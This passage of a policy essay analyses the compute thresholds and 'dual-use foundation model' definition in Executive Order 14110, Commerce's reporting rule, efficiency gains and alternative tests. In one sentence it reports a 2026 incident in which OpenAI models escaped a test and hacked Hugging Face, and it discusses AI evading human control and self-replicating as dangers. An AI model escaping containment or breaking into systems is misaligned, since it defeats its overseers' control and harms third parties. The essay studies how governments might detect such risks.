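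Another law firm, Covington, thought the duty covered only models that both present a "serious risk" and meet the technical conditions (*Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, 2023). This reading fits the structure of section 4.2, where paragraph (a) creates a duty for developers of potential dual-use foundation models and paragraph (b) has Commerce decide which of those models the duty applies to. But a company would then have to judge whether its own model might pose a serious risk, and one that preferred not to report would have a reason to decide that it didn't. Covington found it unclear how the government would determine which models qualified, and advised companies to seek guidance.

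The tests could also apply in sequence. Compute would determine who has to notify the government, and the definition would determine what they then have to report. This reading gives "any model" its ordinary meaning in paragraph (b) and "dual-use foundation model" its defined meaning in paragraph (a). But the order itself has no separate notification step.

Three cases show where the readings differ. The third is an imaginary weather-forecasting model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens of satellite and weather-station data. Training it would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the order's reporting threshold of 10^26.

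| Case | Compute replaces the definition | Both tests apply | Compute first, then the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | No report | No report | No notification |
| Evo 2 | Full report | Probably no report | Notification, but probably no further report |
| Weather model above 10^26 | Full report | No report | Notification, but no further report |

Llama 3 70B would not by itself have triggered a report on any reading, even if it met every clause of the definition. But if Meta had trained another model above 10^26 operations, it would have had to notify the government. If the definition then determined what Meta had to report, the company would have had to account for the weights of "any dual-use foundation models" it held, including Llama 3 70B if it met the capability clause. The definition could therefore have brought smaller models into a report, but only for companies that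 also trained a very large one.

Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, so its case is hypothetical too. Evo 2 is the strongest evidence against requiring both tests. It easily exceeds the biology figure but is probably not a dual-use foundation model, because the definition requires a model to be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Nearly every model trained mainly on biological sequences would fail the definition for the same reason. If both tests applied, the biology figure would cover almost nothing, and courts generally avoid interpretations that leave part of a text without effect.

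If a compute threshold replaced the definition, the weather model's developer would have to describe its security arrangements and any relevant red-team tests, even though the model could hardly help anyone build a weapon. If the threshold applied first and the definition second, the developer would notify the government and explain that the model was outside the definition. Officials would at least know that the model existed and could check the explanation.

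The most convincing reading of the interim test is that compute replaced the definition, because "any model" then has its literal meaning and the biology figure has some effect. Applying the tests in sequence would have been better policy, and Commerce later proposed something close to it.

### The survey of January 2024

Commerce had until 28 January 2024 to impose the reporting duty. On 26 January its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defence-related industries, issued a mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo discussed the plan that day at a Hoover Institution event. According to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), she said companies would have to tell the government about models trained using significant computing power, and about their safety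 testing.

BIS later described the survey's recipients differently, as companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". That phrase comes from section 4.2(a) and includes no compute figure.

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reports that by October 2024 companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. The red-team results are slightly puzzling, because they require a model to test, and BIS had written a month earlier that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Either a few models had already passed the threshold, perhaps before release, or some companies reported on models below it. The survey answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which. If companies did report on smaller models, the threshold mattered less in practice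 than its wording suggests.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The survey was a single exercise, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls a "pilot". The rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September would have made reporting routine. It had two stages:

- Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. The same applied to large clusters.
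- BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.

After a notification, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) says that failure to comply could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The rule covered only American citizens, residents and organisations, and people located in the United States, so DeepSeek would not have had to report from China. The rule's definition of "company" included universities and research centres, so non-profit status alone would not have exempted the Arc Institute.

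The proposal describes the models it covers in three ways. In the preamble, which explains the rule but would not become law, BIS writes that the requirements are "intended to apply to dual-use foundation models that meet technical conditions". That matches Covington's view that a model must pass both tests. Its request for comments refers to "a dual-use foundation model training run" above 10^26 operations. The operative text, which companies would have had to obey, covers "any AI model training run" above that figure and doesn't mention the definition.

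When a rule's text is clear, courts follow it rather than the preamble. Under the text, the developer of the weather model would have had to notify BIS. The definition matters only at the second stage, because three of the four topics that BIS's questions had to address concern only dual-use foundation models. The rule's definition copies all of section 3(k), including the size floor. So the floor could have limited what BIS asked about, but not who had to notify BIS.

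Even at that stage the limit was weak, because the fourth topic included "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security" and BIS could add other topics. A company could not have relied on the definition to avoid questions about a model that worried officials.

BIS also had reason to want reports on harmless models. The Defense Production Act concerns national defence, and the preamble presents the rule largely in those terms. The government needed to know how many companies were developing powerful models, whether defence manufacturers could use them, and whether it should encourage more of them. Reports on safe and reliable models are at least as useful for that purpose as reports on dangerous ones. This makes the broad wording easier to defend, but it also means that the legal basis for reporting supported covering more models than the definition's concern with serious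 risk did.

The proposed rule changed the order's wording in a way that could have exempted large models from reporting. The order's interim test counts all the operations used to train a model, whereas the proposed rule applies to a training run. The rule defines a run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data" and lists both initial training and later fine-tuning as examples. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the order's threshold, but if each stage counts as a separate run, neither exceeds the rule's threshold.

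BIS proposed keeping the threshold for models at 10^26 operations and left the biology figure to a separate survey. For clusters, it proposed raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The estimate covers models and clusters together, so fewer companies could have had a model above 10^26.

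### What became of the rule

BIS took comments on the rule until 11 October 2024. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, which was based on a copy from 15 November. Two months later, Trump revoked the order that had called for the rule.

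Trump's replacement order (Federal Register, 2025) told officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI, or propose to do so. If a change would take time, they had to grant any exemptions the law allowed.

Commerce seems never to have finished the rule, and there is no clear sign that it formally withdrew it. The federal government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed in the 2025 fiscal year, has no entry for it. This is weak evidence, since an abandoned proposal might not appear on such a list. The rule also cited the authority of the Defense Production Act, which does not depend on Biden's order, so a later administration could propose something similar without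 new legislation.

Commerce therefore never set technical conditions of its own. The interim figure of 10^26 remained the order's only compute test for general-purpose models until the order was revoked, almost 15 months after Biden signed it.

### A mistake or a division of labour?

The factor of 2,000 between the two tests for the same term was probably deliberate. Section 4.2(b) would have had little purpose if every dual-use foundation model were subject to reporting, and the official at the briefing described a threshold chosen to miss existing models. It also made sense for testing guidance to cover more models than reporting did, because NIST could write guidance for a hundred models almost as easily as for five, while each report takes up a company's time and needs someone in government to read it.

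The capability clause limits section 3(k) to dangerous models, so the section does not simply describe a wide class. If a model trained with 10^25 operations met that clause, officials had more reason to question its developer than the developer of the weather model. The division makes sense only if the clause is loose enough to cover models that *might* be dangerous. Section 4.2(a) conveys this with the word "potential", which section 3(k) does not use.

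There is a good defense of leaving GPT-4 below the reporting trigger, but it does not extend to later models that stayed below it. A defender could argue that the models below the trigger in October 2023 were already on the market, so officials could test them without a report. Advance warning was valuable only for models that did not exist yet, and the administration expected the most capable of those to pass 10^26. However, officials would have had no right to advance notice of later models that stayed below the trigger.

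The narrow class wasn't entirely within the wide one. If Evo 2 had appeared a year earlier, its developers would have had to report it, but it would probably have fallen outside the class that NIST and the open-weights study had to consider.

The split was reasonable in 2023, but the order should have stated it openly and let officials cover a dangerous model trained with less compute. The European Union's AI Act allows this. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

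A similar power, or a lower trigger, would have cost American companies little. BIS estimated that its rule would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly $100,000 at $300 an hour. If a timely warning is again valued at $1 billion, a $100,000 report is worthwhile for any model with more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being dangerous.

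The Trump administration later tried a test with no fixed compute threshold. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Developers can let the government assess such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners, a review that Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* describes as voluntary. Measuring ability directly could identify a dangerous model that used too little compute to meet Biden's threshold. But officials can only measure a model that already exists, and a company cannot check its own model against a classified test as it could against the 10^26 threshold.

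## Whether 10^26 operations marked out the most capable models

A company can tell from its own records whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, but the threshold is useful only if the models above it are the ones officials most need to know about. In 2023 there were good reasons to expect they would be. By 2026, some of the most capable models had used less compute than the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

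### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using compute. They argue that regulators should use it only to choose which models to examine more closely, and should base the safety measures they require of a company on tests of the models themselves. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency already takes this approach to pollution. It starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and does the expensive work only for contaminants that do.

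Training compute can help identify the most capable models because it correlates with ability. Researchers have found that a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting data, falls predictably as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks.

Compute also has practical advantages. Developers already estimate it in advance to plan their budgets, and a cloud company can verify it from how its chips are used, without seeing the model. Training costs also rise with compute. At a 2024 rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, and of 10^25 at about $7 million. A high compute threshold therefore spares students and small companies, which the size floor does not reliably do.

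Compute is only a proxy for a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that rules built this way easily drift from their purpose. Heim and Koessler include another step: compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk. If, for illustration, each correlation were 0.8 and each quantity affected only the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk.

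Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that a crude proxy is good enough for a first filter. They accepted that better training methods weaken the link between compute and risk but expected this to happen gradually, so much of the disagreement is about how fast the link will weaken.

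### Why the figure exceeded every known model

As of mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the leading models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The European Union set its threshold at the bottom of that range, and the order at the top. By choosing a figure above all existing models, the drafters in effect turned the novelty standard into a number, which concentrates attention on the few models whose abilities are hardest to predict. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives a similar reason. The most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model at 10^26 would be a large step beyond those whose abilities were known.

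The 10^26 threshold could work only if the leading models soon reached it. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute used in training was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the fivefold increase from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations to 10^26 would take about 14 months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a model above the threshold would be expected around May 2024.

No model released while the order was in force was known to exceed its threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data with an estimated total above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI has no estimate for some models, so an earlier one may have exceeded the threshold. xAI presumably did much of Grok-3's training while the order was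 in force, and may have had to report it.

Meanwhile, models below the threshold became more capable. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained with about 1/30 of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek reported that V3 was better than other open-weight models and comparable to the leading closed ones. V3 was newer and more capable than GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, but GPT-4 had used about six times as much compute as V3, and Llama 3 70B about twice as much.

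This is consistent with the scaling laws, which, as Heim and Koessler explain, hold for a given design and training method. If one company trains two models in the same month, the one with more compute will very probably be better. A threshold that stays the same for years compares models built with different methods, and compute alone is much less reliable for ranking those.

### Anthropic's disclosure

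The strongest evidence so far against the 10^26 figure came in December 2026, when Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models fell below it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of the models were well below 10^26, that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and that better algorithms accounted for much of the recent improvement. He concluded that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss quite capable models.

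Anthropic's totals include the later stages of training, but Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their method would give the Claude models even lower totals. In 2024 the later stages usually added about 1% to a model's compute, and the most Heim and Koessler knew of for any large model was 14%.

The later stages have also become more important to what a model can do. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods. One was "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while it answers a question. The order's test does not count that computation because it happens after training.

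If Vladimir Nesov is right that the Mythos and Fable models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold still covered Anthropic's strongest public models in 2026 and excluded some of the Opus models just below them. But in the thread started by backslashN, Nesov used 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0, the same figure Nesov had earlier guessed for the Opus 4 series, where it now looks at least three times too high. Outside estimates are a poor way to check a compute rule, and a cloud company's records would be better.

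A threshold that misses some models may still cover the company that makes them. If the compute trigger applied first and the definition second, one model above 10^26 operations would have obliged Anthropic to report on its smaller dual-use foundation models too. Officials would then have known to ask Anthropic about those models, but they would have had no similar basis for questioning a company whose models all stayed below the threshold.

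A 2026 incident suggests that this gap matters. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI then asked California to toughen an AI safety law that it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside the scope of regulation. If so, this is worse than missing a model with high test scores, because these models had broken into another company's systems.

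### What a sixfold yearly gain would do

Efficiency gains are hard to measure on any one benchmark because the best models soon score close to the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The paper estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so matching a given model takes about a sixth of the compute one year later.

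If *C*₀ is the compute an ability needs today, the compute it needs after *t* years is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / 6^*t*

After three years, the divisor is 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. The table applies this calculation to the capabilities that a model trained with 10^26 operations would have had in October 2023. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million and are not adjusted for later changes in the price of computing.

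| Date | Compute for the same ability (operations) | Cost of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10^26 | $70 million |
| October 2024 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $12 million |
| October 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| October 2026 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $320,000 |

These figures are extrapolated, because no model of that size is known to have existed in 2023 to compare with a 2026 model. Efficiency may also improve faster for some abilities than for others. Li's study found that small models have become much better at reasoning without storing more facts, so the compute needed for an ability that depends on obscure knowledge may not have fallen as much. The figure in the last row is less than twice the compute Google used for Gemma 7B, so it is hard to believe that it holds for every ability.

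DeepSeek-V3 allows a rough check of the estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, when, at that rate, matching GPT-4 would have taken about 1/23 of its compute. V3 used about a sixth and was clearly better than GPT-4, which is consistent with rapid improvement but doesn't confirm the exact rate. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, matching a 10^26-operation model would take just 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, far below the order's threshold.

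Heim and Koessler were right that the change would be continuous, but it was fast compared with federal rulemaking. At sixfold a year, the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a federal rule can take several months to several years to pass through public comment. An agency could choose a sensible threshold that was ten times too high by the time the rule took effect.

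Deliberate avoidance is a smaller problem. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to manipulate, because a company that cuts it will usually get a weaker model. That is true of large cuts, but going from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 0.95 × 10^26 would weaken a model very little. Like Morrison Foerster, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani expected some developers to stay just under a burdensome limit. But in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they also wrote that saving money gave companies a far stronger reason to train efficiently. A company would hardly redesign a training run costing tens of millions of dollars to avoid a report costing about $100,000.

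### Too many models and too few

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but forecasts of how many models will exceed it suggest raising it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 45 to 148. It also forecasts that the number of new models above the threshold will grow each year.

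Epoch AI's median forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. To make the forecast, Epoch extrapolated spending on the largest training run, chip performance per dollar and training length, then estimated how many models would come close to the largest in training compute. It counted only notable models with a new training run of their own, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one. A law that counted every altered version separately would cover many more.

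Both forecasts date from the spring of 2025 and rely on outsiders' estimates of compute. Since those estimates were too high for Anthropic's models, the real counts may rise later than forecast. Epoch AI's range for the start of 2027 ran from about 10 models in its conservative scenario to 80 in its aggressive one.

A fixed threshold can cover too many models and miss important ones at the same time because developers differ in efficiency. Suppose *C* is the number of operations used to train a model, and *e* is how much ability the developer gets from each operation, compared with some reference method. The model's ability then depends roughly on *e* × *C*, but the threshold applies only to *C*.

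Suppose that models become dangerous at the level of capability the reference method reaches with 10^26 operations. A developer five times as efficient reaches that level with 2 × 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 misses the dangerous models it trains with between 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Lowering the threshold to 2 × 10^25 would catch them, but it would also cover every safe model that developers using the reference method train in that range. No single threshold avoids both errors. As computing gets cheaper, more companies with ordinary methods will pass any given threshold, while the most efficient ones can build increasingly capable models below it.

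The lower threshold is better for a reporting duty, because needless reports place little burden on developers. Anthropic has reached a similar view about regulation in general. According to IT之家, the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

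David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 operations. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he says it is about 100 times below the leading models, which he puts at roughly 10^27 operations, and argues that its costs would fall on smaller developers. He had earlier said that Anthropic wrote a bill using this threshold, and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

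Anthropic's disclosure weakens the first of those claims. Some frontier models used less than 10^26 operations, so the proposed threshold is less than ten times too low for them, if it is too low at all. The concern about small companies is sounder, because training with 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price keeps falling. But restricting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic recommends, would protect start-ups better than a high threshold does.

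### What reports can teach in aggregate

Narayanan and colleagues doubted from the start that compute "or any other predetermined criterion" could predict how risky an individual model would be. On this view, a better threshold would not solve the problem. They still saw some value in reporting, because many reports together could give the government a better picture of risks across the industry.

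A good defence of a crude filter is that officials can learn about the industry as a whole, such as how fast abilities are growing or how well companies protect their weights, without identifying the one model that will cause harm. But the reports have to come from a fair cross-section of leading developers, and a threshold of 10^26 operations selects those that use the most compute. In 2026, officials would have learned about the largest training runs but much less about how far other models had come with a fraction of the compute. That progress may be the most important trend of the period. The same defence therefore also favours a lower threshold, together with questions about ability as well as compute.

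### Five ways to repair the threshold

The order already contained one remedy, since it required the Commerce Department to update the "technical conditions" for reporting. That phrase is broad enough to allow a lower threshold, a test of ability or both, so the department could have adopted almost any of the alternatives below without a new order. The department kept the threshold at 10^26 operations in its proposed rule of September 2024.

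A threshold can stop being useful even when officials have the power to update it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the American export controls that defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An AI threshold is even harder to maintain, since Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower it as training becomes more efficient and to raise it if officials learn that the models it covers are harmless.

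The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have adjusted over time, because its alternative test compared a model's expected performance with that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The level of ability would have stayed fixed while the compute needed to reach it fell. If that compute fell sixfold a year, it would have been about 2.8 × 10^24 operations by 2026, low enough for the test to cover most new large models. This suits the danger standard, because an ability that was worrying in 2024 does not become safer when it takes less compute to reach.

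The clause had two practical problems. First, Epoch AI dates the first known model above 10^26 operations to February 2025, so developers had no public model from 2024 to compare with and would have had to guess how one would have scored. Second, any agency that tried to settle this by publishing a new number each year might have been sued. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses this clause as an example of wording that companies could challenge.

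The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, but it lets a company show that its model does not. Regulators can also designate models below that figure. The Act can therefore exempt harmless models above the threshold and cover dangerous ones below it. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, however, so the burden may become heavy.

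President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, from October 2024, defined a frontier model by performance instead of compute, as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. This definition stays current as models improve, and it would cover a frontier Claude model regardless of its training compute. But officials can apply it only after a company has trained the model, and it stops covering models that fall behind. In 2026 it would not cover a cheap model with GPT-4's abilities, even if those abilities were dangerous.

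A frontier-relative rule can also use compute, by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would bring in a steady 14 to 16 models a year, a manageable number for an agency. But the rule would still miss models that efficient developers train with less compute. If the largest run used about 10^27 operations, as Sacks's figure implies, the threshold would be 10^26, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would again fall below it.

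A novelty test fits the purpose of a reporting duty better than the other tests, but someone has to decide what counts as unfamiliar. The obvious simple ways to decide are compute and benchmark scores, which bring back the problems the test was meant to avoid.

The table applies four of these tests to the reference models. It omits the updating power, whose effect depends on how officials use it.

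| Model | EU: above 10^25, or designated | SB 1047, May 2024: equal to a 10^26 model of 2024 | 2024 memorandum: near the cutting edge at release | Novelty at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 3 70B | Only if designated | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Only if designated | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
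| Evo 2 | No, not general-purpose | Probably not | No, not general-purpose | Probably |
| Claude, a 2026 release | If above 10^25 or designated | Probably | If at the frontier | If at the frontier |

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes another yardstick, proposed for a different purpose by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wants companies to compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought this much better than compute alone because it reflects gains in efficiency. It would rate DeepSeek-V3 the same as an equally good model trained less efficiently. But Kaplan points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so it leaves out a growing share of what makes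 them capable.

For a duty that only requires companies to file a report, the European combination of a threshold and designation is the best of these, provided that officials lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Developers can check the number in advance, and officials can still designate a model like DeepSeek-V3. A serious limitation is that officials can designate only models they already know about, so the early warning that reporting was supposed to provide has to come from somewhere else for models below the threshold.

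## High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk

The compute trigger could miss a capable model because it measured only the compute used in training. The capability clause in section 3(k) covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk", however little compute they used, but the order never explained how high the performance or how serious the risk had to be. The clause also covered models that could easily be modified to reach that level of performance, which raises separate problems.

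### How high, and how serious?

Whether a model's performance is high depends on what it is compared with. GPT-4's performance was high compared with other models in 2023 and is low compared with them now. The performance of a chatbot that knows as much as a mediocre virologist isn't high compared with that of human experts, though a novice might find the chatbot very useful.

The order's weapons example uses another comparison, between what non-experts could do with the model and without it, and requires the difference to be substantial. Researchers call this difference "uplift". The cyber example instead requires the attacks to be "powerful" and the range of targets to be wide. The example about escaping human control sets no threshold.

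"Serious risk" is just as open, because risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Let *N* be the number of people who try to make a weapon in a year, *q*₀ the chance that each succeeds without the model, *q*₁ the chance with it, and *H* the harm from one success. The model then adds to the expected harm each year by

*N* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *H*

Suppose 50 people each year attempt an attack that could kill thousands of people, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. On average, there would be a successful attack every 20 years instead of every 200, which is a serious risk. But the model's users would still fail 999 times in 1,000, so it hardly performs at a high level in the ordinary sense. Conversely, a model might answer every exam question about viruses correctly and add almost nothing to the danger, because the hard part is the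 laboratory work.

The clause makes most sense if "high" means high enough to create a serious risk. Officials would then look at uplift and give exam scores little weight. The wording allows that reading but doesn't require it.

### What an open-ended list adds

The words "such as by" make Section 3(k)'s list of dangerous tasks open-ended, which has already proved useful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, tracks AI self-improvement as one of three areas. Anthropic also tests whether its models could automate AI research. Section 3(k) doesn't mention that ability, but a model that had enough of it to threaten security could still meet the definition. With a closed list, the President would have had to amend the order to cover such a model.

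The weapons example covers only help to non-experts, but a model might instead speed up a trained team. The open list also fills this gap. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic concludes that without safeguards the model could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". Such help is surely a serious risk to security, even when the recipients are experts.

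The drawback is that a company can never be sure its model is outside the class. "National economic security" might include skill at manipulating markets, and "security" might include skill at writing propaganda. Other parts of the order give some guidance. In the Federal Register text, the opening section lists fraud and disinformation as "societal harms" and mentions national security separately, which suggests that the drafters didn't regard every harmful use as a security risk. Section 2 includes critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks, although section 3(k) doesn't list it.

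Courts often interpret general words by looking at the specific examples beside them. All three of the order's examples involve large-scale harm, so a court would probably accept an attack on the power grid as a similar danger and reject ordinary consumer fraud. Mass propaganda is harder to classify, and a lawyer could not reliably tell a developer whether it counts.

### A second list in the same order

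The list of test results that companies had to report, in section 4.2(a)(i)(C), overlaps with the definition's list of dangers without matching it.

| Danger | Example in the definition? | Named among the test results? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, for non-experts | Yes, for non-state actors |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, for non-experts | No |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes, if powerful and against many kinds of target | Yes, at any level |
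| Evading human control by deception | Yes | No |
| Self-replication or propagation | No | Yes |
| Influencing real or virtual events | No | Yes |

Some of these differences matter. A terrorist group with a trained microbiologist is a non-state actor, but it has an expert. A model that copies itself onto other computers may escape its developer's control without deceiving anyone. "Influencing real or virtual events" is broad enough to cover both a propaganda campaign and software that opens a dam's floodgates.

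There was a good reason for the mismatch, since the two lists had different purposes. Officials can reasonably ask about self-replication before they know whether it is dangerous, but a definition of dangerous models should name the dangers its drafters are confident about. Still, a company reading both lists would have to guess whether self-replication alone could bring a model under the definition. It probably could, because the definition's list only gives examples and the government had shown its concern by asking for the results.

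More seriously, the reporting requirement was circular. Companies had to report test results for dual-use foundation models, but whether a model counted as one depended largely on those results. At first, companies had to report only results they already had, so a company that had run no tests had nothing to report and no evidence that its model met the capability clause. The compute trigger avoided this problem by bringing the largest models to officials' attention whether or not anyone had tested them.

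### Surveillance and military targeting

The lists also reflect a view of which dangers matter most. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers concentrated on hypothetical weapons of mass destruction and neglected how armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. This work involves finding people and things and deciding which to attack.

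Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models can connect ordinary personal data to a target list, because companies train them on personal information from websites and data brokers. Information that helps an advertiser reach someone can also help an army identify and locate that person. Rules based on compute or on access to weights don't address this, because they leave the data in the model. Khlaaf and colleagues add that outsiders can sometimes extract training data by querying a model. They recommend that developers remove personal data from training sets, and they suggest that military AI may need to be kept separate from commercial models.

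They cite three systems that Israel used in Gaza, called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, as evidence of the harm that error-prone targeting can do to civilians, but acknowledge that none is a foundation model. Their evidence about foundation models is mainly proposals, such as the contractor Primer's advertisements for software that writes targeting reports from public sources. These proposals show that armed forces and their suppliers were interested in using foundation models, but not how well the models performed.

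Section 3(k) can already be read to cover these uses, because its list of examples is open and it refers to "security" without qualification. A commercial model that let a hostile government locate American soldiers from their families' photographs would pose a serious risk to security on any natural reading. The criticism also applies more to the wider debate than to the definition, because two of the definition's three examples aren't about weapons of mass destruction.

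The reply doesn't fully answer the criticism. The capability clause requires high performance, but much of the harm that Khlaaf and colleagues describe comes from poor performance, when a system picks out the wrong person and soldiers trust it. Even an open-ended list of dangers can't cover a model that is dangerous because it is bad at its task. The order also focused largely on risks to the United States and left military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate memorandum, so foreign civilians whom an American or allied army might misidentify were outside its main focus.

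Adding surveillance to the list would also make the capability clause too broad. Surveillance involves tasks that are ordinary for a modern chatbot, such as summarising reports, recognising places in photographs and matching names across documents. If being good at these tasks counted, nearly every large general-purpose model would satisfy the clause, and it could no longer be used to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Khlaaf and colleagues identify a real danger, but rules on personal data and military use would deal with it better than a broader definition of dangerous models.

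### Who measures ability, and when

Developers can't test a model before it exists, and even tests of unfinished versions may not produce a clear result until shortly before release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its Astra model. It had rated earlier models "high", one level lower. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. The company released the model two days later, so a government that relied on the finished assessment would have had almost no time to respond.

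The order gives no number for "high" performance, and the omission is harder to excuse because experts have not agreed on one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several new biology tests for the company's critical level and says that setting a threshold is "difficult" for three of them. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts and treated the resulting figures as provisional. Astra scored 0.40 on one protein test, below the threshold of 0.60, but it would have reached the threshold if the experts had favoured 0.40.

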